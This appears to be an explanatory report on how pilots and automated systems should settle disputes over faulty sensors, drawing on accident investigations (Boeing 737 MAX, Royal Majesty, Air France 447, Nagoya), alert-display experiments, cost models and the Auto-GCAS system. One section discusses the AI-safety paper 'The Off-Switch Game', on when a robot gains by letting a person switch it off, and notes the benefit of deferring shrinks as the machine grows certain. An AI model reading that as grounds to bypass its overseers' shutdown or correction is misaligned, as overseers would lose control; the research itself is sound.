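A US law of December 2022 requires both additions, but its deadlines depend on when the FAA certifies a later model, the MAX 10. Newly built aircraft must have them starting one year after that certification, and aircraft already in service starting three years after it. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the start of 2026, so the law allowed airlines to fly other MAX models without either addition throughout that year.

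Requiring the pilots' consent would probably have prevented both crashes, provided that MCAS did nothing when they didn't answer. Both crews were too busy to study a proposal, and without an answer the stabiliser would have stayed where it was. But the pilots might also have agreed. If MCAS had asked a pilot to approve nose-down trim because the angle of attack was too high, the shaking control column would have seemed to confirm the danger. Both the shaking and the proposal would have come from the same vane.

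Requiring the pilot's consent would also defeat the purpose of MCAS, which has to change the feel of the column while the pilot is pulling on it. Comparing two sensors gives most of the protection without requiring consent.

### A quiet change of source: the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. This method does not account for wind or current.

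The receiver sounded a brief series of beeps and added "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (solution) to its screen in small letters. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions as if they came from satellites. Late the following evening, the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles off course. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt.

The position error grew to 17 miles over nearly 34 hours, an average of about half a mile per hour, which was too gradual for a check for sudden jumps to catch.

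The autopilot compared the receiver's position with one it had calculated separately and gave an alarm if they were too far apart. But it calculated its position by dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log as the receiver. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both positions had the same errors, so they stayed close together and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

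The ship also carried a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio transmitters on land. The air taxi's pairwise test would have made matters worse here because, given all three positions, it would have passed the two wrong ones and flagged the Loran as unreliable.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the officers relied too heavily on the automated system and did not properly check its positions against independent sources, though they had opportunities to do so. The chief officer saw the radar echo of a buoy marking a wreck and mistook it for a different buoy that he expected at about that position. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts later reported lights and discoloured water that did not fit the ship's supposed position. The NTSB also blamed the company's training and the design of the bridge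 equipment.

A consent step would have helped more in this case than in the other three. The officers had hours to answer and a second receiver to consult. If the system had needed their consent to continue without satellites, they would have learned the one fact they lacked, that the satellite signal was lost. They might well have agreed, since dead reckoning is a reasonable stopgap in open ocean, but they would then have had reason to use the Loran and look for the loose cable.

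Asking only once would not have been enough, however, because the officer on watch an hour out of Bermuda could have approved the change and gone off duty without telling anyone. Several later watches would then have steered by the estimate. Approval of a stopgap like this should expire, and the warning should stay on the main display until the satellite position returns.

### A sudden handover: Air France 447

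On Air France Flight 447, the automation handed control to the pilots without recommending anything. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The flight computers compared the airspeed readings, found them inconsistent and stopped using them. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual stall protection.

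The BEA found that the pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The sensor fault made the airspeed wrong for only 29 seconds on the captain's display and 54 seconds on the standby instrument. The probes were clear for most of the fall, and the aircraft could have flown normally if the pilots had got it out of the stall.

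A second judgement about sensors then misled the crew. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which makes sense on the ground because the vane that measures the angle needs moving air to line up with. But this aircraft was falling with its nose high, at an angle of attack of around 40 degrees, and its measured airspeed dropped below the limit, so the computers rejected correct readings and the stall warning stopped.

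When the pilot lowered the nose, the airspeed rose above 60 knots, the readings became valid again and the stall warning returned. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it seemed to cause a stall that raising the nose would cure. The pilots had no angle-of-attack display to show them what was happening.

Requiring the pilots' consent before changing sensors would have achieved little, because ice had affected all the probes at about the same time and the computers had no reliable source of airspeed to recommend. The autopilot also needed a reliable airspeed, so it could not have stayed on until the pilots agreed to take over.

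The crew mainly lacked an explanation. They received messages about the functions they had lost, but no clear message that the airspeeds disagreed. The aircraft's pitch display was still correct, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on setting a known pitch and engine power, but the pilots never began it.

### Opposing commands: Nagoya

The China Airlines Flight 140 accident shows what can happen when an automated system does not recognise an override, although no sensor failed. On 26 April 1994, the first officer was flying an Airbus A300 by hand on approach to Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally operated the go lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to disengage that mode, but it stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, perhaps to help them return to the descent path, and it began commanding a climb.

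The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser, in the nose-down direction. The autopilot responded by moving the whole stabiliser the other way, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. For a while the two movements roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft kept flying fairly steadily, and the crew received no warning of how far the stabiliser had moved.

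The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling increased engine power. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra power pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, found he could not hold the nose down and decided to climb away. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

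On this aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. Airbus knew of three earlier incidents in which pilots had struggled against the autopilot in a similar way, and in 1993 it had offered a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard enough. Airbus only recommended the change, and China Airlines had not yet modified this aircraft.

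Another request for consent might not have changed the outcome, because the autopilot was already following the crew's instructions. They had operated the go lever and engaged the autopilot, although they did not want what the two actions did together. They needed an override that worked. A steady push against the autopilot is good evidence that the pilot disagrees with it, and after the modification the push would also have overridden it.

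At Nagoya, the captain noticed the wrong mode and said so, but the crew still could not get out of it. In the experiment by Dehais and colleagues, the operators' joystick always overrode the robot, but most of them did not know why the robot was turning back. A workable override therefore needs both a control that takes effect and a display that shows what the automation is doing.

Part of this problem recurred on the 737 MAX 24 years later, with the directions reversed. The pilots pulled back while the software trimmed the nose down, and again the stabiliser was more powerful than the elevators. Earlier 737s had a switch in the control column that stopped the automatic trim when the pilot pulled against it, but Boeing had disabled that switch for MCAS.

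### Faults that did not end in an accident

All four cases come from investigations of serious accidents, so they are a biased sample. They show how an arrangement can fail, but not how often it does. There may be nothing to investigate if a crew correctly rejects a bad sensor and lands on time, or if software correctly overrules a tired pilot and the flight continues normally.

Investigators have searched for and found some of the missing cases. The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable airspeed while cruising, and all 13 crews kept control. So the handover that ended in disaster on Flight 447 had worked many times before, although some of those crews had not recognised the problem either. The three earlier crews who had fought their autopilots as the Nagoya crew did also landed safely.

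Boeing counted 25 occasions over 17 years on which the stall warning on a 737 had activated during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors. The fleet flew more than 240 million hours in that time, a rate of about one activation per ten million flight hours. On the older models, a faulty sensor could shake the control column and disturb the displays, but it could not trigger MCAS. A faulty sensor was more dangerous on the MAX, even if it failed no more often, because Boeing had given its readings more authority.

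British Airways Flight 919, an Airbus A320 from Düsseldorf, was approaching London Heathrow on 6 July 2026 when one of its air-data units failed and set off a stall warning. The crew continued in a backup flight-control mode and made an urgency call. At 3,000 feet a second stall warning sounded, and there may have been an abrupt recovery manoeuvre. The crew declared an emergency and landed without further trouble. British investigators have provisionally classed the event as a serious incident, according to *AAIB untersucht Mayday-Notfall bei British Airways* (2026), a report on the German aviation site aero.de.

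The investigators' early statement does not establish whether the second stall warning was also false. If it was, the crew may have manoeuvred sharply near the ground to escape a stall that was not happening. If the warning was true, the crew had a reason to doubt it because the first had been false.

False warnings can also lead to repairs before anyone is hurt. In August 2026 the FAA proposed a rule for angle-of-attack sensors on the Boeing 737-300, -400 and -500, which are older than the MAX. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* that the proposal followed false stall warnings on another type of aircraft, the MD-90, during acceleration at the end of the climb. Water had entered around the vanes' pivots and frozen because some sensors did not produce enough heat. Boeing found that some of the older 737s use sensors with the same weakness.

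The rule would require airlines to fit heaters to the cases of both sensors and test them repeatedly. It would cover 133 aircraft registered in the United States. The heaters would cost about $2,125 per aircraft, but some aircraft would also need other changes costing up to $109,883. Heating both sensors matters because moisture on the ground can reach both the left and right vanes. If both froze at a similar angle, as two of the vanes did on XL Airways Flight 888T, comparing them would not reveal the fault.

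## What helps operators decide which sensor to trust?

The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 received many alerts, but none identified the faulty sensor. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a correct pitch display and a procedure that relied on it, but they never began the procedure. Better displays, alerts, training and procedures might help crews like these, but they all take operators' time. People may also like a display that doesn't improve their decisions.

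### Showing the readings

A display can show the sensors' readings side by side so that the operator can judge the alert. In the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants almost stopped ignoring alarms when they had access to the raw data, but each check took about eight seconds. We can use the experiments' scoring to estimate whether the checks were worth the time.

Participants checked alarms about equally often whether 10 per cent or half of them were true, although checking was a good use of time only when half were true. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, a difference of four. When 10 per cent of alarms were true, ignoring one without checking therefore lowered the score by 0.4 points on average. A check took eight seconds, in which participants could have earned about 1.2 points by working on chemical orders, which took roughly ten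 seconds each and earned 1.5 points. When half the alarms were true, an unchecked decision lowered the score by two points on average, so checking was worthwhile. In flight, a missed fault can do far more harm, so checks would be worthwhile even if few alerts were true.

People may not check alarms when they are busy. When Manzey and colleagues added another task, three of the 12 participants who had the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90% of those alarms, although they could still check them.

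*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of presenting a robot's advice. In an online game, participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen. The robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and its advice was right 70 per cent of the time. One display showed only the robot's finding and recommendation. A second added a bar that compared the robot's sensor reading with the threshold for danger. A third included all of this and seven thermal images from inside the building.

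The researchers fitted a model to the choices and response times of 196 people. In most situations, participants who trusted the robot were most likely to stop trusting it when they had the images, which helped them reject bad advice. When workload was already high, the images were the most likely to keep it high, and the bar was less likely to do so than the recommendation alone. But the model estimated trust from agreement and workload from response time, so these results don't directly show how much each display improved decisions.

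The game's rules limited how much time the images could save. A search took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30 per cent chance of meeting gunmen, so following the advice took an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, and always wearing heavy armour would have been faster. Half the buildings contained gunmen, so somebody who read the images perfectly would have averaged five seconds, two fewer than with heavy armour every time. Taking two extra seconds to read the images would have cancelled that saving.

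Extra evidence can also lead people to accept a wrong answer, as the cited sources seem to have done in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment. Side-by-side readings can mislead operators in the same way if two sensors share an error.

Showing the size of the disagreement in familiar units could save some reading time. The message "AOA DISAGREE" gives no size, and a severity bar like the one in the 2025 air-taxi copilot doesn't show what the error means for the flight. If the display reads "GPS 60 metres east of laser and inertial", the pilot can compare the gap with the width of the street. Akash and colleagues' experiment did not test familiar units, because the robot's bar showed a level of danger rather than a distance. Knowing the size of a gap doesn't tell the operator which sensor is wrong.

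Designers of large systems must also choose which readings to leave out. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) proposes calculating the smallest set of readings that still lets the operator follow the task, with more readings for operators who trust the automation less. In the paper's example, a robot must stay above a minimum speed. Showing its speed is enough, and so is showing its position, because the operator can see how fast the position changes. Acceleration alone is not enough, because the operator would not know the starting speed.

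Vinod and colleagues applied the method to a model of a power grid, and their guarantees cover the calculation, not operators' performance. The method assumes that the automation works correctly. If a sensor may be faulty, the smallest set is a poor choice, because the operator needs a redundant reading to notice the fault.

### Graded alerts

A likelihood alert has several grades, such as a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested such alerts on 44 students, who did a similar chemical-plant task but could not check the containers. All three versions of the system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which about 29 were true. The researchers told participants how often alerts of each grade were true.

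| Grades of alert | Alerts given, with the share that were true | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One | 68 red (43%) | 38 |
| Two | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Three | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with two grades of warning than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The numbers of missed faults and chemical orders did not differ significantly. Grading helped participants concentrate on the most likely faults, but it also gave them a reason to ignore the others. With two grades, about 15 of the 29 real faults produced only a yellow warning, and participants ignored roughly three-quarters of those warnings.

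Participants given three alert grades acted on most red and amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, as if the system had only two states, so the extra grade may not have been what helped. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

In another experiment, graded alerts made performance worse. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and blades. The software either labelled every bag "Danger" or "Safe", or also used "Warning" and "Possible safe" when it was less certain. When the software was right 90 per cent of the time, students detected forbidden items significantly less well with the graded labels than with the two basic ones. Their sensitivity, *d*′, with graded labels averaged 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone. At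 70 and 80 per cent reliability, detection did not differ significantly between the two formats.

The graded labels contained useful information. At 90 per cent reliability, Zhou set the software to give the less certain labels to 16 bags in 100, and those bags accounted for six of the software's ten expected errors. The students with graded labels still did worse, but there were only six of them at each level of reliability, so the result needs repeating with more people.

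The students' ratings did not match their performance. At 70 per cent reliability, they rated the graded labels highest for reliability and competence, but neither these ratings nor the students' detection of forbidden items differed significantly between formats. At 90 per cent, they gave the highest ratings to a format that hid every bag the software judged safe. Zhou left that format out of the performance comparison because hiding bags changed the task, so its high ratings are not evidence that it helped students find more forbidden items.

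In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watching for traffic conflicts also did no better with three alert levels than with two.

The probability stated in a sensor alert is accurate only if it is based on a good estimate of how often the sensor fails, because a detector's alerts are less often true where faults are rarer. A GPS alert labelled "50 per cent likely" might be accurate among tall buildings, but that figure might be far too high over open country, where GPS fails less often.

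### Belief, disbelief and ignorance

In *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, a presentation for the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Couch and Miller (2025) propose a cockpit display to help a military pilot decide whether a target is friendly, neutral or an enemy. The display distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, which a single probability cannot do.

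For each sensor, the display shows belief (evidence for a classification), disbelief (evidence against it) and ignorance (missing evidence). In the underlying logic, the three add up to 1. A sensor with strong evidence on both sides might have a belief of 0.5, a disbelief of 0.5 and no ignorance. A sensor that has detected nothing would have an ignorance of 1. An ordinary display might show "50 per cent" for both sensors.

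The system also combines the sensor readings into an overall judgement, which in Couch and Miller's example is "enemy", although one sensor indicates "neutral". The pilot can decide which sensors to rely on, or look for more information. Couch and Miller report no test with pilots, so they have not yet shown that their proposal improves decisions.

The display would also take time to read, since three sensors would have nine values. Combining them creates a further problem if the sensors share an error. Couch and Miller cite a rule by Jøsang for combining two independent judgements with beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂ and ignorance *u*₁ and *u*₂:

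*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁)/(*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂),

*u* = *u*₁*u*₂/(*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂).

If two sensors each have a belief of 0.7 and an ignorance of 0.2, combining them gives a belief of 0.78 and an ignorance of 0.11. That is reasonable if the sensors are independent. But if a laser scanner and an inertial unit share the same error, the second adds no new evidence, and the display would still show ignorance falling by almost half.

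### The US Army's test of transparency and consent

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a desktop simulation. In each of four ten-minute sessions, the aviators had to respond to lights, tune radios, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel, all at once. An automated system could take over any of these tasks and perform it at a level of about 80 per cent, or 85 per cent for the moving circle. The system took tasks over and handed them back based on a model's estimate of the aviator's workload.

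The researchers had every aviator try all four combinations of two displays and two kinds of handoff. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for acting, with some control over how the system decided, while the opaque display had no such panel. In voluntary handoffs, the system suggested a change and the aviator decided. In forced handoffs, the system made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

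The measures included task scores, heart activity, pupil size, eye movements and questionnaires. The researchers also paused the simulation at intervals to ask participants what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table except the last.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
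|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio task, out of 100 | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Noticing the current state, 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding it, 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Voluntary handoffs significantly improved radio scores and understanding. But one of the understanding questions was about which tasks had been automated, and this is easier to answer for someone who made the change themselves. Voluntary handoffs also significantly lowered scores for noticing the current state. They had no significant effect on the combined measure of workload.

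Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs increased trust, but the aviators' answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. The clearest difference was that aviators spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. The researchers count this as trust, but the automation was imperfect, so it could also be the lack of checking that leads to automation bias.

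Vogl and colleagues' findings on transparency are weak evidence for hiding information from pilots. The researchers conclude that the transparent display increased workload and impaired multitasking, monitoring and prediction, and they recommend opaque displays by default. But the published averages for all three abilities are better with the transparent display, and only understanding is worse, so either the averages or the conclusion must have the direction wrong. The aviators' own workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays, and neither did the combined measure of trust. The study also did not involve choosing between sensors, and the panel explained an estimate of workload, not evidence of a fault.

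### Training with deliberate failures

Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises Brode's argument that operators should train both with and without automation, so that they know what it can do, when to override it and how to manage if it fails. This is a recommendation rather than a test result. An instructor can also make the automation fail on purpose, for example by having it give a false GPS alert or recommend a bad replacement for GPS. The trainee then finds out whether their decision was right, which a pilot in service may never learn.

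Earlier experiments suggest that such training needs to be realistic. In Dehais and colleagues' study, robot operators practised the low-battery return once, but most still fought it during a demanding task. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out the shaking column and the other alerts. A useful exercise would include all the symptoms and come without warning while the trainee was busy.

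Too many staged failures could teach pilots to reject true alerts. If 95 per cent of alerts in service are true, a pilot trained on alerts that are true half the time would require evidence 19 times as strong as they should before accepting one, by the formula *β* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the proportion of alerts that are true. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees the real rate, if it is known.

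### Procedures that use an independent source

When pilots doubt an airspeed reading, they can set the pitch angle and engine power that their handbook lists for the aircraft's weight, altitude and flap setting. In steady flight, these settings produce a known speed, which keeps the aircraft safe while the crew work out which instrument is wrong. The pitch reading comes from inertial sensors, so blocked airspeed probes do not affect it.

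Pitch can reveal a false airspeed reading. In level flight with the same weight, air density and flaps, *V*² is inversely proportional to *α* − *α*₀, the wing's angle above the one that produces no lift. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 250 knots with this difference at 5 degrees. If the displayed speed falls to 120 knots but the aircraft stays level at the same pitch, the display must be wrong, because level flight at 120 knots would require nearly 22 degrees, at which most wings would have stalled.

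The crew of the A321 near Bilbao used their handbook's pitch and power values to confirm that their airspeed was right. The crew of Flight 447 had a similar procedure but never began it. These are single cases, not controlled tests, but they show that a procedure helps only if the crew recognise when to use it. An alert could prompt them by naming both the fault and the check, for example "GPS doubtful: compare with radio beacon".

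The check should come before the operator agrees to a switch, as it did with Apollo's landing radar. An air taxi travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres during a ten-second check, so its pilot may first need to slow down or climb clear of any buildings.

The procedure must also specify a source that does not share the suspected fault. On the Royal Majesty, checking the Loran-C receiver would have exposed the error that the autopilot's own comparison missed. The instruction "check your position" alone does not help an air-taxi pilot in cloud with no beacon in range, so the procedure should also cover what to do when no independent source is available.

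## When should the machine act without waiting for consent?

While the operator checks a doubtful sensor, the system keeps using it. An air-taxi pilot with ten seconds to spare can compare the map with the river below, but two seconds is too short for that, and a pilot who has fainted can't respond at all. Engineers disagree about whether the software may switch sensors by itself in the last two cases.

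### The two positions

In the human-centred view that Billings set out for aviation, operators must have the final say because they are responsible for safety. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic applies the same idea to cars by requiring drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". It seems unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not prevent, and software can misread a situation that the operator understands. A warning fits this view because the operator still decides how to respond.

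Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, objects that a warning may not help a driver who is distracted, misinterprets it or has too little time to react. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, also question the argument from responsibility. They argue that if an operator had almost no time to decide, it may be unwise to blame them for an accident just because they held all the authority. They conclude that safety may sometimes require the machine to take authority on its own initiative.

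### Inagaki's probabilities

Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver behind does not react. A computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes. In either case it must recognise the danger, which it does with probability *s*, and recognise that the driver is not braking, with probability *b*. A warning works only if the driver then brakes in time, with probability *w*. The chance of preventing a collision is therefore

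*sbw* with a warning,

*sb* with automatic braking.

Since *w* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many collisions as a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently, and that the brakes and the warning always work when the computer triggers them. If *s* is 0.95, *b* is 0.99 and *w* is 0.8, a warning prevents 75 per cent of collisions and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent.

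The computer can also falsely detect danger. It does so equally often in both designs, but a false warning only annoys the driver, whereas needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this but do not weigh the two harms against each other, so their formulas do not show that automatic braking is safer overall.

Whether the machine should act without waiting for consent depends partly on how rare danger is. Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply in 100 of every million moments when a driver is not braking. With the figures above, automatic braking prevents 19 more collisions than warnings do. If the computer wrongly detects danger in one safe moment in 1,000, it also brakes needlessly about 990 times, or more than 50 times for each extra collision prevented. Automatic braking is then worthwhile only if a collision does more than about 50 times as much harm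 as a needless stop.

Automatic braking can also start later than a warning, because it does not have to leave the driver time to react. The computer can use the extra time to collect more evidence and make fewer false judgements.

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. Here the computer would have to stop the driver from changing lanes. Under "hard protection", it ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under "soft protection", it makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can override it by turning the wheel harder. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change.

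Inagaki and two colleagues tested these ideas in a driving simulator with a computer that made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection, in which the computer blocked a lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but may resist one that stops them from doing something they want to do.

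An air-taxi pilot who does not answer an alert is like the driver who fails to brake, while a pilot who refuses to change sensors is like the driver changing lanes. The experiments therefore support the later copilot's five-second time-out more strongly than they support changing sensors against the pilot's wishes. A button that let the pilot undo the automatic change would be a form of soft protection.

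### The cost of waiting

A simple model can show when it is worth asking the operator. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is right and *h* the chance that the operator answers correctly. *M* is the cost of keeping a bad sensor and *F* the cost of dropping a good one, which the first section called *F* and *S*. The delay costs *d*. The expected cost of waiting for the operator's answer is

(1 − *h*)(*pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*) + *d*.

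Keeping the sensor has an expected loss of *pM*, and switching has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. Software that decides alone will choose the option with the smaller expected loss. In the table, *M* is 100, *F* is 20 and the operator is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the alert is right | Software's choice if it decides alone | Cost of deciding alone | Cost of waiting, without delay | Waiting is better if *d* is below |
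|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Keep the sensor | 1 | 1.04 | Never better |
| 20% | Switch | 16 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| 50% | Switch | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 90% | Switch | 2 | 4.6 | Never better |

When the alert is 90 per cent likely to be right, waiting for consent is worse than acting without it, even if the operator answers instantly. The software is wrong more often than the operator, but its only mistake is dropping a good sensor. Most of the operator's mistakes would be refusals of true alerts, which do five times as much harm. The operator would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time to make asking worthwhile at this level.

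If asking causes no delay, it is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is right is between about 1 and 79 per cent. It helps most at 17 per cent, where keeping the sensor and switching have the same expected loss, so the software has no basis for choosing between them.

Waiting does harm mainly when the sensor is bad. If each second on a bad sensor does 2 units of harm and half of all alerts are right, each second of waiting does 1 unit of harm on average. At that rate, asking does more harm than good if the pilot takes longer than seven seconds to answer.

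The model assumes that the operator always answers. If nobody answers under management by consent, the sensor stays in use and the expected loss is *pM*. When the alert has a 90 per cent chance of being right, this loss is 90, compared with 2 if the software switches. The case for letting the software act alone is therefore much stronger when the operator doesn't answer than when the operator answers but may be wrong.

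### When the operator and the machine err together

The model also assumes that the operator is equally accurate whether the alert is true or false. Automation bias makes this unlikely, because a biased operator accepts true and false alerts alike. Let *a* be the chance that the operator accepts a true alert and *r* the chance that the operator refuses a false one. If the software would otherwise switch at once, waiting is better only when

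(1 − *p*)*rF* > *p*(1 − *a*)*M* + *d*.

The left side is the loss the operator prevents by catching false alerts. The right side is the loss from refusing true ones, plus the loss from the delay. In Skitka's experiment, students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, which would make *r* about 0.35. If an operator like that accepted every true alert, and half of all alerts were true, waiting would be better only if *d* were below 3.5, half the earlier limit. If the operator never refused a false alert, asking would only add delay.

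Errors shared between sensors also affect *p*. Software that assumes the sensors fail independently might estimate a 90 per cent chance of a GPS fault when the true chance is 50 per cent. It would switch at once, having calculated an expected loss of 2 when the true figure is 10. A pilot who could see the river might catch the mistake, but one who looked only at the map probably would not.

### The off-switch game

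Research on AI safety has produced a similar result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that is uncertain whether a person would want it to take some action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, even though the robot's objective depends only on the outcome. Waiting is strictly better if, given the robot's information, the action could be either good or bad.

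The sensor example fits this structure. Compared with keeping the sensor, switching gains 100 if the sensor is bad and loses 20 if it is good. If the two are equally likely, switching at once gains 40 on average. Letting a perfect operator decide gains 50 on average, because the operator allows the switch only when the sensor is bad. The difference of 10 is the loss from deciding alone in the earlier table. The benefit of waiting shrinks as the software becomes more certain, and disappears when it is completely certain. Operator mistakes also reduce the benefit and can turn it into a loss.

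The comparison is limited because the robot in the game is uncertain about what the person wants, which people usually know better than a machine does. In a sensor dispute, the pilot and the software both want the correct position and may both be wrong about it. The game therefore supports deferring to a pilot with good independent evidence, but gives little reason to defer to one in thick cloud. The basic game also leaves out the harm that delay can do.

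### A system that does not ask

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft to stop it hitting the ground. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014. Pilots can black out in hard turns or lose their sense of which way is up. Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

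According to Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, the system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

A 2005–06 study for the US Department of Defense found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. This fits Inagaki's argument, since an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning.

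The designers wanted the system to act so late that pilots would not object. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. The designers used those 1.5 seconds as their whole margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted manoeuvre.

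Under the cost model, acting alone is much better here. By that point, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so the danger is very probably real. A needless pull-up usually does little harm, and there is no time to ask the pilot. If *p* were 0.99, *M* 1,000 and *F* 10, waiting for a pilot who was right 95 per cent of the time would have an expected cost of about 50, even ignoring the delay, compared with 0.1 for acting alone.

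Even so, the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015). Pilots can also switch the system off in flight. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that pilots can override it, but does not describe how. In one case, the system began a pull-up after a student pilot blacked out. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

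Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals as a minimum when announcing that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count may be out of date, because the company's page gives it alongside plans for 2019 and 2020. The count also excludes any needless pull-ups.

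Testing provides some evidence of reliability. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If those pull-ups were independent trials, the failure rate in similar conditions was probably below one in 550.

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, describes pilots' initial resistance to the system as fierce. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that the biggest reason they came to trust the system was its success in avoiding false alarms. When researchers asked test pilots for the highest level of automation they would accept in the system, 65 per cent chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the human. These pilots knew the system well, so their views may not represent those of ordinary squadron pilots.

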